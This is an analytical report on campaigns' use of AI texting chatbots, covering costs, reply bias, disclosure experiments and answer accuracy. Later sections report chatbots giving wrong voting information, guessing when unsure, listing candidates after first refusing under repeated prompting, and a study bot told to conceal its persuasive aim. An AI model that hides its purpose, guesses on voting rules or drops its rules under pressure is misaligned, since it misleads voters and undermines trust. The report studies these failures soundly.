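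Seven cents is close to what other companies charge, though it is more than the 1 cent that Scola gave for a simple text in 2024. Vottiv, which sells voter data and texting to campaigns, lists prices of 3.5 to 4.5 cents per segment of up to 160 characters. The Wisconsin opening message ran to more than 170 characters, so it needed two segments and would have cost 7 to 9 cents at those prices. Convos may pay less than that to send texts in bulk, so the 7 cents could still include a charge for the AI. Vottiv's prices make the secondhand figure of $84,000 more believable.

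Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that running the LLM costs about 5 cents per conversation. At that price, 21,316 conversations would have cost about $1,100. Sending five replies of two segments each would add another 35 to 45 cents per conversation. Most of the $3.94 per conversation therefore pays for texting people who never answer. If twice as many people replied, the cost per conversation would fall by almost half, far more than the 5 cents saved if the LLM were free.

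This also limits how much a campaign saves by replacing people with an AI. If a paid texter earns $20 an hour and spends five minutes on each conversation, wages add $1.67 per conversation. That brings the total to about $5.60 on the higher count, assuming the texts themselves cost the same. Using an AI instead cuts the total by about 30 percent. A campaign with enough volunteers saves nothing on wages. For a program like this one, the AI's speed and capacity are probably worth more than the savings.

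### What it costs to win a supporter

Campaigns care more about the price per vote than per conversation. If 1 conversation in 25 wins a supporter, the Wisconsin program won about 850 supporters at $99 each using the higher count of conversations, or 400 at $210 each using the lower count.

The rate of 1 in 25 probably comes from a misreading of Lin and colleagues' US presidential experiment. The chatbot moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, but those points measure strength of preference, not votes.

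Lin and colleagues found changes in vote choice of 2.1 percentage points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump, or about 1 person in 47 and 1 in 71. The change was larger in the Canadian experiment, where the share of people choosing Mark Carney rose by 5 percentage points after they talked to the chatbot that supported him. Vargiu and Nai, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), estimate that the effect of ordinary advertising is realistically less than one percentage point.

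| Share of conversations that win a supporter | Where the rate comes from | Cost per supporter, 21,316 conversations | Cost per supporter, 10,000 conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.0% | Chatbot for Carney, Canada | $79 | $168 |
| 4.0% | The 1-in-25 assumption | $99 | $210 |
| 2.1% | Chatbot for Harris, US | $185 | $394 |
| 1.4% | Chatbot for Trump, US | $279 | $596 |
| 1.0% | Upper end for ordinary advertising | $394 | $840 |

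All the experimental rates are probably too high for texts, because the participants had agreed to a full conversation, while someone who texts a campaign may only ask where to vote. That includes the Canadian rate, which may seem the better guide to Wisconsin because many voters there knew little about either candidate.

Chen and colleagues noticed this kind of difference in their data. They recruited some people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and others through ads on platforms owned by Meta, Facebook's parent company. The transcripts suggested that the Prolific participants were easier to persuade or more willing to engage.

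### Chatbots compared with video ads

The best-known estimate of what AI persuasion costs also comes from Chen and colleagues, who in May 2025 put it at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This comparison depends heavily on one assumption.

The researchers first ran two survey experiments, in which chatbots and videos were about equally persuasive. In the first experiment, the chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers then tested what it costs to get people to chat. Meta ads costing $199.74 brought in 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of the LLM. Offering people $1 to chat lowered the cost per conversation to $2.64, and on Prolific it was $2.39. If 5 conversations in 100 persuade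 someone, each persuaded voter costs $74 through the Meta ads, $53 with the $1 offer and $48 on Prolific.

An unpaid conversation cost $3.68, close to the $3.94 from Wisconsin, although one team used online ads and the other used texts. Finding someone willing to talk to a political chatbot may cost around $4, at least at 2025 and 2026 prices.

The researchers used YouTube ads that viewers can't skip, at $50 per thousand views, as the traditional side of the comparison. People pay less attention to an ad on YouTube than to a video in a paid study, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14 percent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 percent, which reduced the effect from 5 points to 0.05 and produced the $100 estimate. They didn't reduce the chatbots' effect.

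With the median answer instead, the ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The chatbots would then cost seven to ten times as much, even if they worked as well in real life as in the experiments. If their effect also shrank to 14 percent of its experimental size, they would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They were so pessimistic about ads because campaign persuasion often has minimal effects in the field and experts tend to overestimate it. But which method looks cheaper depends on the discount, and nobody has measured the right one for chatbots.

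In the same team's later experiments, newer models were about 50 percent more persuasive than a video ad. That would cut the chatbots' cost per person persuaded by a third, which isn't enough to close a seven-to-one gap. "Persuaded" also means something different here than in Wisconsin, because these participants changed their minds about a policy, and a voter can change her mind about college tuition without changing her vote.

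### Why a larger budget runs into a limit

Chen and colleagues consider finding enough willing listeners a bigger obstacle than the price. Their Meta ad offering $1 reached 8,253 people, of whom 102 (1.2 percent) wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 (0.9 percent) wrote at least two. These rates are similar to the reply rates in campaign texting. More than a quarter of the people who started stopped after one message despite the payment. The researchers estimated that showing the ad to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Recruiting through Prolific is cheaper, but the platform had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 votes.

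Texting has a similar limit. With a reply rate of 1.8 percent and one supporter won for every 25 conversations, a campaign gains one supporter for about every 1,400 people it texts. A state legislative candidate with 50,000 voters in her district could text them all for about $3,600 and gain 36 supporters. Spending ten times as much wouldn't let her reach more people, because she would already have texted every voter in the district. She could text them again, at the risk of annoying the 98 percent who didn't reply. This weakens the argument that AI texting lets small campaigns catch up, although 36 votes can decide a very close local race.

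The opening message may do more than the conversations, because it also affects people who never reply. *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters* found that a single text raised the share of inactive voters who updated their registration from 9 to 10 percent in Rhode Island and from 4 to 5 percent in Ohio. In the 2018 midterms, ordinary texts brought out one additional voter for every 400 people texted, which would cost about $29 per additional voter at Wisconsin's 7 cents. At that rate, texting a list of 1.17 million people would bring out about 2,900 additional voters, far more than the 400 to 850 supporters the conversations might have won.

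The comparison is less favorable for a list of undecided people. If 55 percent of the 2,900 additional voters chose Taylor and 45 percent chose Lazar, Taylor's lead would grow by only 290 votes. On a list of Taylor's supporters, nearly all 2,900 would add to that lead. A campaign that mainly wants votes would therefore usually do better to text its own supporters a reminder to vote.

### What a campaign can learn from 1 or 2 percent

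Some campaigns use AI texting mainly to listen to voters. CBS News describes the aim as hearing "from more voters than before", and 10,000 replies are more than most state campaigns get. But the people who reply are self-selected, and their reasons for replying may be connected to their opinions.

Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters to ask which issue matters most to them. One in five cares most about property taxes, and these voters are angry enough to reply five times as often as everyone else.

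| | Care most about property taxes | Care most about something else | All voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People texted | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Reply rate | 5% | 1% | 1.8% |
| Replies | 1,000 | 800 | 1,800 |
| Share of people texted | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Share of replies | 56% | 44% | 100% |

The campaign's dashboard would show property taxes as the top issue for a majority of voters, when it is the top issue for only 20 percent. Texting a million people wouldn't help, because 56 percent of the 18,000 replies would still be about property taxes. A poll of only 400 randomly chosen voters, if all of them answered, would usually be within about 4 points of the true figure.

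Real polls have this problem too, because many people refuse to take part. Pollsters reduce it by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, such as young people. A campaign could weight its text replies by age and voting history, which it already has in the voter file. But that wouldn't correct the error in this example, because voters of the same age and voting history reply at different rates depending on what they think about property taxes.

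Vendors don't seem to have published the age, party or voting history of the people who reply. Missey says some people talk more readily when they know they are texting an AI, so a campaign's choice of whether to disclose the AI may also bias who replies.

The replies are still useful for questions that don't require a representative sample. If 40 people in one town ask where to vote, the campaign can check whether the county has moved a polling place. If several voters think the candidate wants to close a school, the campaign knows that a rumor exists, though not how many people believe it. The replies also show what words voters use to talk about an issue, which helps a campaign write ads and poll questions.

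Sudden changes can also be informative. If 5 percent of replies mention a hospital one week and 30 percent do the next, something has probably happened. But the event may only have made a small group more eager to write, so the campaign can't conclude that six times as many voters care about the hospital.

A campaign can get firmer results by assigning opening messages at random, for example by asking half its list about housing and the other half about schools. If 1.5 percent reply to the housing question and 1 percent to the schools question, housing is the better way to start a conversation with these voters, but that doesn't show that more of them care about housing than about schools.

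To find out what the majority who ignored the text think, the campaign has to reach some of them another way, such as by phoning a random sample and asking the same question. In the invented example, about 19 percent of them would name property taxes, so the campaign would learn, before rewriting the candidate's speech, how misleading its 1,800 replies had been.

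## How voters judge outreach by AI, and what disclosure does

Voters can think less of a campaign for using AI even if they never answer its texts, so reply counts don't capture the effect. In February and March 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured this "AI penalty" by comparing how people rate outreach by a person and by a chatbot.

### The AI penalty

The experiment had 1,800 participants in the US and 1,800 in the UK. Each named a political issue that mattered to them, then read a short description of a campaign on the opposite side contacting them about it. The researchers randomly varied whether the description featured a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the campaigner or chatbot only shared information and answered questions or used persuasion techniques to change the participant's mind. This 2×2 design separates the effect of AI from the effect of persuasive intent.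 The researchers also preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

Participants then rated the outreach on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how far the average rating moved.

| Rating | AI instead of a human, US | AI instead of a human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
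| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| Threat to freedom of choice | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid such campaigns | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

In both countries, AI had no detectable effect on willingness to take part, and persuasive intent clearly lowered it only in the UK. All the other differences were statistically significant. Persuasive intent mainly made people feel pressured. AI made them feel less pressured than persuasive intent did, but it did more to convince them that campaigns shouldn't operate this way and to worsen their view of the organization.

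People were as willing to talk to the chatbot as to a person, yet more inclined to avoid campaigns that use one. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that the chatbot didn't reduce willingness because it was already low, since hardly anyone wants to discuss an issue they care deeply about with the other side. That can't be the whole explanation, because persuasive intent did lower willingness in the UK from the same starting level. The questions also differed, as one asked about a single conversation and the other asked what people would do if campaigns commonly worked this way. A campaign could therefore see normal reply rates this year while making voters more likely to block political texts in the future.

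In the US, the penalties for using AI and for trying to persuade are roughly additive. The results imply an average acceptability of about 4.2 for a person who informs, 3.6 for a person who persuades, 3.5 for an AI that informs and 3.1 for an AI that persuades. In the UK, the penalties partly overlap. Persuasive intent and AI each lowered the rating for positive impact by about 0.5 points on their own, but by only 0.6 together. The researchers had predicted the opposite, that people would find persuasion especially objectionable when an AI did it.

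American participants found a chatbot that only provides information roughly as unacceptable as a person who uses persuasion techniques on them. This is awkward for vendors, who often describe their bots as answering voters' questions.

However, participants in the experiment only read a description of a chatbot and never talked to one. Someone who thinks of spam when they read "AI campaign chatbot" might still be pleased to get a correct answer about early voting within 30 seconds. The campaign in the description was also always an opponent's, while real campaigns text many of their own supporters. The AI penalty could be smaller among supporters, but the experiment didn't test this.

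### Whether disclosure brings more replies or fewer

Andrew Missey has the impression that some people talk more when they know they are texting an AI. His evidence is anecdotal, but it comes from real conversations. He also acknowledged to Campaigns & Elections that other recipients are reluctant to talk to an AI.

His account can be true even though AI made no difference to average willingness in the experiment, because some people may prefer a chatbot while others dislike it. In the UK, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the more people avoided political conversations, the more willing they were to talk to the AI relative to a person. The American results pointed the same way but were too weak to be conclusive. Someone who hates arguing about politics might well find it easier to question software than a volunteer. But Americans who considered AI risky were less willing to talk to the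 chatbot.

But disclosure can make the average conversation longer without making anyone write more, because it may put off people who would have written only a few messages. Suppose that without disclosure 100 people reply, of whom 50 write 2 messages each and 50 write 10, for an average of 6. If disclosure puts off 40 of the people who would have written 2, and the other 60 write as many as they would have anyway, the average rises to 8.7.

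A campaign could measure the effect of disclosure by randomizing its opening message. One group would get "Hi, I'm an AI assistant for Maria Ruiz. Which local issue matters most to you?" A second group would get the same question from the AI after "Hi, I'm texting for Maria Ruiz." A third group, texted by volunteers, would show how AI compares with people. The campaign should count replies and messages per person texted, and count opt-outs separately. About 43,000 people in each group would be enough to tell a reply rate of 1.2 percent from one of 1 percent. The campaign would also have to survey people who didn't reply, because the AI penalty may be largest among them. It could run the undisclosed version only where the law allows it, and some voters would reasonably object to being part of the experiment.

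### Whether a label weakens persuasion

Telling people they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to make the AI less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked 1,500 people in the UK to chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a prominent label before and during the chat saying the content was AI-generated. A third saw the label and the bot's actual instructions, which were to argue for the policy and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

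Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure and by 13.1 with the label. When people could read the instructions, it rose by only 6.3. People who could read them also found the conversation more manipulative, considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. The label alone had no such effects.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the AI penalty, because the two experiments made different comparisons. The earlier one compared a chatbot with a person. In this one, the label added almost no information, since at least 98 percent of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 30 percent remembered seeing one.

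Voters who are used to peer-to-peer texting may mistake a texting bot for a volunteer, since it writes only a sentence or two from an ordinary phone number. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found similar uncertainty about written arguments in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written case for a little-known policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. Of those who weren't told, 39 percent thought a person had written it and 31 percent thought an AI had.

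The messages raised support by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that effect or to how accurate people thought the messages were. But older participants reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, which matters to campaigns because older people vote at higher rates. The data are from July 2024, when fewer people had used AI, and the label described the AI as an expert, which would not be true of a campaign's bot.

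*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports similar evidence from two group-chat experiments, in which a bot joined groups of four or five people discussing AI in healthcare and added arguments they had missed. The bot broadened the discussion even when its name identified it as an AI.

A campaign whose bot introduces itself as an AI can therefore expect to lose little persuasive effect among people who stay to talk. Disclosing intent reduces the effect more, but the loss in texting may be smaller than in the British experiment, because a voter who gets a text about Maria Ruiz from her campaign already knows what the campaign wants. The 6.3-point result also comes from showing people an instruction to conceal the bot's purpose, which would make almost anyone suspicious.

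None of these experiments shows how many people disclosure drives away before the conversation starts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to chat for at least two rounds, whereas a voter who gets a campaign text can just delete it. After those two rounds, the participants who had read the instructions wrote slightly more messages than those who had seen no disclosure, so the ones who felt manipulated stayed to argue.

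### Disclaimers in campaign ads

Research on ads has found worse results for campaigns that disclose their use of AI. In 2024, researchers at New York University showed more than 1,000 people ads from fictional candidates, some with AI disclaimers. People rated the candidates "less trustworthy and less appealing" when the ads had disclaimers, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*.

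Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes a newer study from the foundation of the AAPC, the political consultants' trade group. The researchers made two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate, one without AI and one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Different groups watched each version with or without the line "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" and recorded their reactions from moment to moment. Approval dropped sharply when the line appeared, even in the ad made without AI. Large type reduced trust more, while many viewers missed the small type. People who knew more about technology were less likely to lose trust.

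Many AAPC members use AI, and the group presents the study as a warning to lawmakers. Still, the drop for the ad without AI shows that viewers were reacting to the disclaimer rather than to anything artificial in the ad. The wording probably contributed, since "manipulated" is close to an accusation, while the Wisconsin texts only introduced a virtual assistant. An ad disclaimer also interrupts a message that people are already watching, while a bot can introduce itself as naturally as a volunteer would. The ad studies give reason to expect that disclosure in texts will reduce trust somewhat, but they don't show by how much.

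Evidence from commercial advertising is mixed. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes an analysis of eight studies in which disclosing the use of AI lowered ad click rates by 2.23 percentage points. Click rates are more useful than ratings for predicting replies to texts because they measure behavior instead of stated opinion. But the research firm MediaScience found that labels did not harm video ads, according to TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*.

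### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans want campaigns to disclose their use of AI. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), which surveyed 1,000 adults that May, found that 74 percent thought campaigns should always have to disclose when they use AI to write, edit or generate messages, while 3.5 percent said disclosure shouldn't be required. Anchor Change reports that in a Rainey Center for Public Policy poll of 1,010 likely voters the same month, 78 percent considered disclosure of AI-generated content very or somewhat important.

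Voters are also wary of the uses closest to AI texting. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* reports that 43 percent in the Rainey Center poll accepted campaigns using AI to analyze voter data, but only 26 percent accepted using it for personalized messages to voters. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports an earlier survey, from April 2024, that asked 1,199 Americans about 15 uses of AI. In that survey, 64 percent said automated interactions violated campaign norms, the same share as for deceptive robocalls, and 53 percent said the same of using AI to transcribe recordings.

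It is less clear whether voters would act on this dislike. In the Verasight survey, 45 percent said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI to write materials such as websites, ads and canvassing scripts, 44 percent said it would make no difference, and 11 percent said they would be more likely to. But people are poor at predicting their own votes, and many of the 45 percent may never have considered voting for the candidate they had in mind.

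In a June 2024 experiment with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, Jungherr and colleagues told some participants that candidates of one party had used AI to deceive voters. Participants disapproved, but none of the three groups rated the party significantly lower than a control group did. In a related experiment, reading about such deception raised support for completely stopping AI development and use from 29 to 38 percent.

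If parties lose no favor over deception, a campaign that merely fails to mention its texting bot probably risks little if voters find out. That may be less true of a little-known candidate. Most Americans have firm opinions about the two parties, but a voter who has never heard of Ruiz could easily form a first impression of her from a story about secret chatbots.

### The disclosure dilemma

Telling voters that AI wrote a text respects them, because they want to know and often can't tell for themselves. But a campaign that discloses may lose trust and replies while its opponent stays silent and faces no consequences. The invented figures below show how many conversations a campaign gets from the same number of texts, depending on whether it and its opponent disclose.

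| | Opponent discloses | Opponent doesn't disclose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign discloses | 900 | 600 |
| Campaign doesn't disclose | 1,100 | 700 |

The campaign and its opponent face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the opponent does, the campaign gets more conversations by not disclosing, and the opponent can reason the same way. If neither discloses, each gets 700 conversations, but each would get 900 if both disclosed.

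The figures rest on two assumptions that nobody has tested for campaign texts. One is that disclosure reduces replies. If Missey is right that it doesn't, campaigns have no reason to hide their bots and there is no dilemma. Campaigns don't act as if they believe him, since few of the professionals in the Anchor Change survey always disclosed AI in voter-facing material. The other is that hidden bots make voters suspicious of every political text, including those from honest campaigns. Such suspicion seems likely once the practice is widely known, because a voter who suspects a bot can't easily check.

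A common rule would address the dilemma, because no campaign would lose to a rival by being honest if every campaign had to disclose. If campaigns obeyed the rule, it would also help those that use volunteers, because voters could trust that a text without a disclosure came from a person. Sanders and Schneier called for such a requirement in 2023, arguing that voters might feel differently about being persuaded by a chatbot than by a neighbor. Competition alone seems unlikely to make campaigns disclose, since parties suffered so little in the experiment on deception.

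Julie Sweet, the AAPC's director of advocacy and industry relations, argues that disclosure laws haven't made things clear to voters. The association's study found that disclaimers affect different groups of voters differently, and it questions a "one-size-fits-all approach", according to Campaigns & Elections. A broad rule could also require the same label on a fabricated video and on an email that a staff member shortened with an LLM. Katie Harbath writes in Anchor Change that "AI was used" is about as informative as "computers were involved". She proposes that campaigns publish their own AI policies and decide for themselves where to draw the line on lightly edited text. Because texts are private, a dishonest group could ignore a rule with little risk, so the rule would burden only honest campaigns.

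Most of these objections concern ads and drafting. They have much less force against a narrow rule requiring an AI to identify itself at the start of a conversation, and Harbath herself thinks a chatbot talking to a voter needs to do so. The possible loss of trust isn't a good reason to exempt texting bots either. If voters think less of a campaign once they know a bot is writing, they consider that fact relevant, and hiding it takes advantage of their ignorance. The AAPC's result for the ad without AI is different because that ad's disclaimer misled people.

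A rule that only requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI would do little to protect voters from persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that regulators should also require disclosure of what a chatbot is trying to do, in a form that outsiders can audit. In a text, that could take one more sentence: "I'm an AI, and Ruiz's campaign has told me to try to win your vote." Campaigns would object, with some justification, that this is unfair because human canvassers don't have to announce their instructions. But a canvasser at the door wearing a Ruiz badge makes the purpose more obvious than an "assistant" offering to answer questions does.

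## Whether the answers are accurate and stay on message

A voter who knows an AI is texting her still can't tell whether its answers are true. A texting bot can fail in four main ways, and each harms different people. The examples in the table use the invented candidate Maria Ruiz and the voter Dana.

| Failure | Example | Who is harmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False statement about a candidate | The bot writes that Ruiz's opponent voted to close a hospital, when he voted to keep it open | The opponent, and voters who believe it |
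| Wrong voting information | The bot sends Dana to a polling place that closed after 2024 | Dana, who may miss her chance to vote, and the candidate she would have chosen |
| A promise the candidate never made | The bot tells a homeowner that her taxes will stop rising next year | The homeowner, and Ruiz, who has to keep the promise or disown it |
| Offensive output that a recipient provoked | An opponent's supporter gets the bot to insult a religious group and posts the reply | The group, and Ruiz |

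Wrong voting information can do the most lasting harm to a voter, because she can't recover a lost vote once the polls close. Campaigns have the least reason to fix false claims about an opponent, since those claims may win votes.

### What approved material can and can't prevent

Giving the LLM approved material makes mistakes less likely because the LLM doesn't have to rely on its training data, but it can still get answers wrong when a question goes slightly beyond that material. Suppose a voter whose mother turns 66 next year asks whether Ruiz's tax freeze for homeowners over 65 would help her mother. The bot might reply that her mother will qualify then. But if the plan also requires ten years of ownership and the approved material doesn't mention it, the bot will have made a promise that Ruiz never made, even though the material was accurate.

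LLMs also leave out exceptions when a question is broad. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models on a Utah rule that mail voters must write four identification digits with their ballot. A ballot without them still counts if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about the rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned this exception. They also asked three broader questions about voting by mail, the kind a voter who doesn't know the rule exists would have to ask. Only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the exception.

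The best evidence that giving a chatbot documents helps comes from nonpartisan tools. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave California voters either a chatbot with access to the official 2024 voter guide or a traditional digital guide. Those with the chatbot became better at answering in-depth questions about the ballot measures. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in which users of a chatbot based on data from Ballotpedia, an election encyclopedia, rated it accurate and unbiased. These ratings are weaker evidence because people who need a voter guide often can't tell when it is wrong.

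Campaigns write their material to win, and a bot can't correct what is false or one-sided in it. If Ruiz's staff write that her opponent "voted for higher taxes 12 times" and count procedural votes to reach 12, the bot will repeat the claim. A second LLM that compares the reply with the material will approve it, because the two match. In a real case reported in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), ChatGPT put a Georgia county in the wrong congressional district because it relied on a website with the same mistake. The site's owner has since fixed the mistake.

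### How well chatbots answer election questions

Several groups tested general-purpose chatbots before the midterms. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports how ChatGPT and Google AI answered common voter questions in two rounds of tests. De la Fuente and colleagues asked chatbots about voting rules in ten states, in English and Spanish. Schaul and Duncan of The Washington Post had six chatbots make voter guides for an address in every US county. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers Forum AI's study of four chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes an NPR report from the day before the election on tests of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG).

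| Test | Date | Type of error | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | Verifiable factual error | 6.9% (Google AI), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Forum AI, from Bloomberg Government | Published May 2026 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% (English), 18% (Spanish) |
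| IFPG, from Bot Mutiny | October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Published October 2026 | Wrong House district, where the guide named one | 22% |

These figures don't form a trend, because the researchers asked different questions and counted errors differently. The 0 percent overstates how well the chatbots did. During that round, Google AI began answering many election questions with only a list of links, so those answers contained few claims that could be wrong. ChatGPT made no factual errors but left out candidates in 88.9 percent of its answers about who was running for governor. Schaul and Duncan's 22 percent covers only the guides that named a district. The chatbots named no district for 48 percent of addresses, so about 11 percent of all the guides named a wrong one.

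The questions about voting rules in the June and October tests come closest to what a voter might text a campaign, and in both, about one answer in eight contained errors. In the IFPG data, 5.9 percent of answers could have misled someone into missing a deadline or skipping a required step, for example. The June figure may overstate the national error rate because the researchers chose several states whose rules had recently changed.

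Recent changes caused many of the errors. In Arizona, five of the six models gave an old deadline for voters to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot, five business days after Election Day. The 2026 deadline is five calendar days after. A voter who followed the old rule could arrive on Tuesday, November 10, two days too late. The same problem affects campaign bots, since polling places and districts can change late in a race.

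In some ways, a campaign's bot is easier to keep accurate than ChatGPT. It covers one race, so a staff member can check the few dozen facts that voters are likely to ask about. The voter file also includes addresses, which a general chatbot usually lacks, so the bot could look up the right polling place for anyone who hasn't moved.

AI-generated replies may be less reliable in languages other than English. Tom Carroll advertises that Convos replies in any language. However, de la Fuente and colleagues found that 71 percent of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55 percent of Spanish ones. Most of the gap came from missing details. Literal translation also caused confusion, for example between voting locations and county election offices. A campaign with approved material only in English should have a Spanish speaker check the Spanish replies.

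Accuracy also varies by model. In June, 89 percent of English answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were accurate and complete, compared with 61 percent from Meta's Muse Spark. In the October tests, Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic objected that the researchers had partly used its API, which other companies use to build products on Claude, and that some safeguards may not have been active there. IFPG replied that its own comparison found similar answers on the website. The use of the API makes the result more relevant to AI texting, because a vendor that builds on Claude would normally use the API too.

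### How often models guess

An LLM that can't answer a question correctly can decline to answer or guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) designed a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics to penalize guessing. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guesses on, out of those it fails to answer correctly.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate in November 2026 at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. For October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for the slightly older Gemini 4 Argon. The two Gemini models show that more capable models don't always guess less, but the rate can fall quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51 percent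 for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 59 percent rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right, so it isn't the share of all its answers that are false. It also doesn't predict how often a texting bot will be wrong, because the test makes models answer difficult questions from memory, while a campaign's bot has documents to consult and can pass a question to staff. But the bot may run on a cheaper model than the ones tested, and instructions to persuade may make it less accurate, as they did in some experiments.

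The rates are most relevant to questions that the approved material doesn't cover. Suppose voters ask 1,000 questions, and the bot lacks both the material and the knowledge to answer 100 of them correctly. If the test's rates applied, a bot built on GPT-6.2 Astra would give 59 wrong answers and one built on Gemini 4 Carbon would give 11. Without changing models, the campaign could reduce those numbers to about 12 and 2 by adding material until only 20 such questions remained.

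### Recipients who provoke the bot

Approved material does less to prevent offensive replies when a recipient tries to provoke them, because the recipient isn't asking for facts. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and vendors can add instructions and filters, but a model may comply after first refusing. When NPR asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for, all five declined at first, but four listed candidates after further prompting. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time".

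OpenAI replied that NPR had set out to get a particular response and that most people don't use ChatGPT this way. This is fair for ordinary voters, but a hostile recipient would do what NPR did. A safeguard that worked in 999 of 1,000 conversations would still fail about 21 times in 21,316 conversations, the higher count from Wisconsin.

Models are better at rejecting false claims about elections. In the June tests, they refuted 91 percent of the misleading claims that researchers sent them in English, so a bot would probably not agree with a voter who texts it a well-known rumor about rigged voting machines. However, the researchers sent only single messages, and they caution that models may accept false claims more often in a longer conversation.

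It isn't publicly known how often campaign bots make these errors. The July 2026 article by Javaid includes Nathan Rifkin's warning about false and offensive replies but no case of either. The absence of cases is weak evidence that the bots are accurate, because the conversations are private, most clients are unnamed, and a voter who gets a wrong answer may never find out. It is slightly better evidence that the bots avoid offensive replies, since someone who provokes one usually wants other people to see it.

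### The vendors' safeguards

Handing difficult conversations to staff works when the software can detect the difficulty, as with an angry voter or a question that has no match in the approved material. The handoff doesn't catch wrong answers that are stated confidently, because they look like any other reply. Staff should be able to manage the workload, since they would get about 24 conversations a day if 5 percent of 10,000 conversations over three weeks needed a person.

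Staff can also review transcripts, but they can't read everything. At one minute each, 21,316 conversations would take 355 hours, or about nine weeks of full-time work, and the Wisconsin program lasted less than three weeks. A daily sample would catch common errors, and the campaign could then search for everyone who got the same wrong answer and text them a correction, which it couldn't easily do after a volunteer's mistake on a doorstep. But a campaign that chose IONCandidate because Subtext advertises it as needing no manual oversight may never review the transcripts.

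For voting information, a campaign could add a simpler safeguard by having ordinary software attach a link to the state's official election website to every answer. For States United, the most important measure of whether a chatbot serves voters is whether it directs them to that site. ChatGPT mentioned the site in only 39.4 percent of answers. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar recommendation to AI companies in CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*.

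### What an outside check would need

Researchers could test a campaign's bot by recruiting voters who got its opening message and having them send it a fixed list of questions. They would need to recruit many voters and repeat the questions, because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports on MIT researchers studying how chatbots' answers differ between people.

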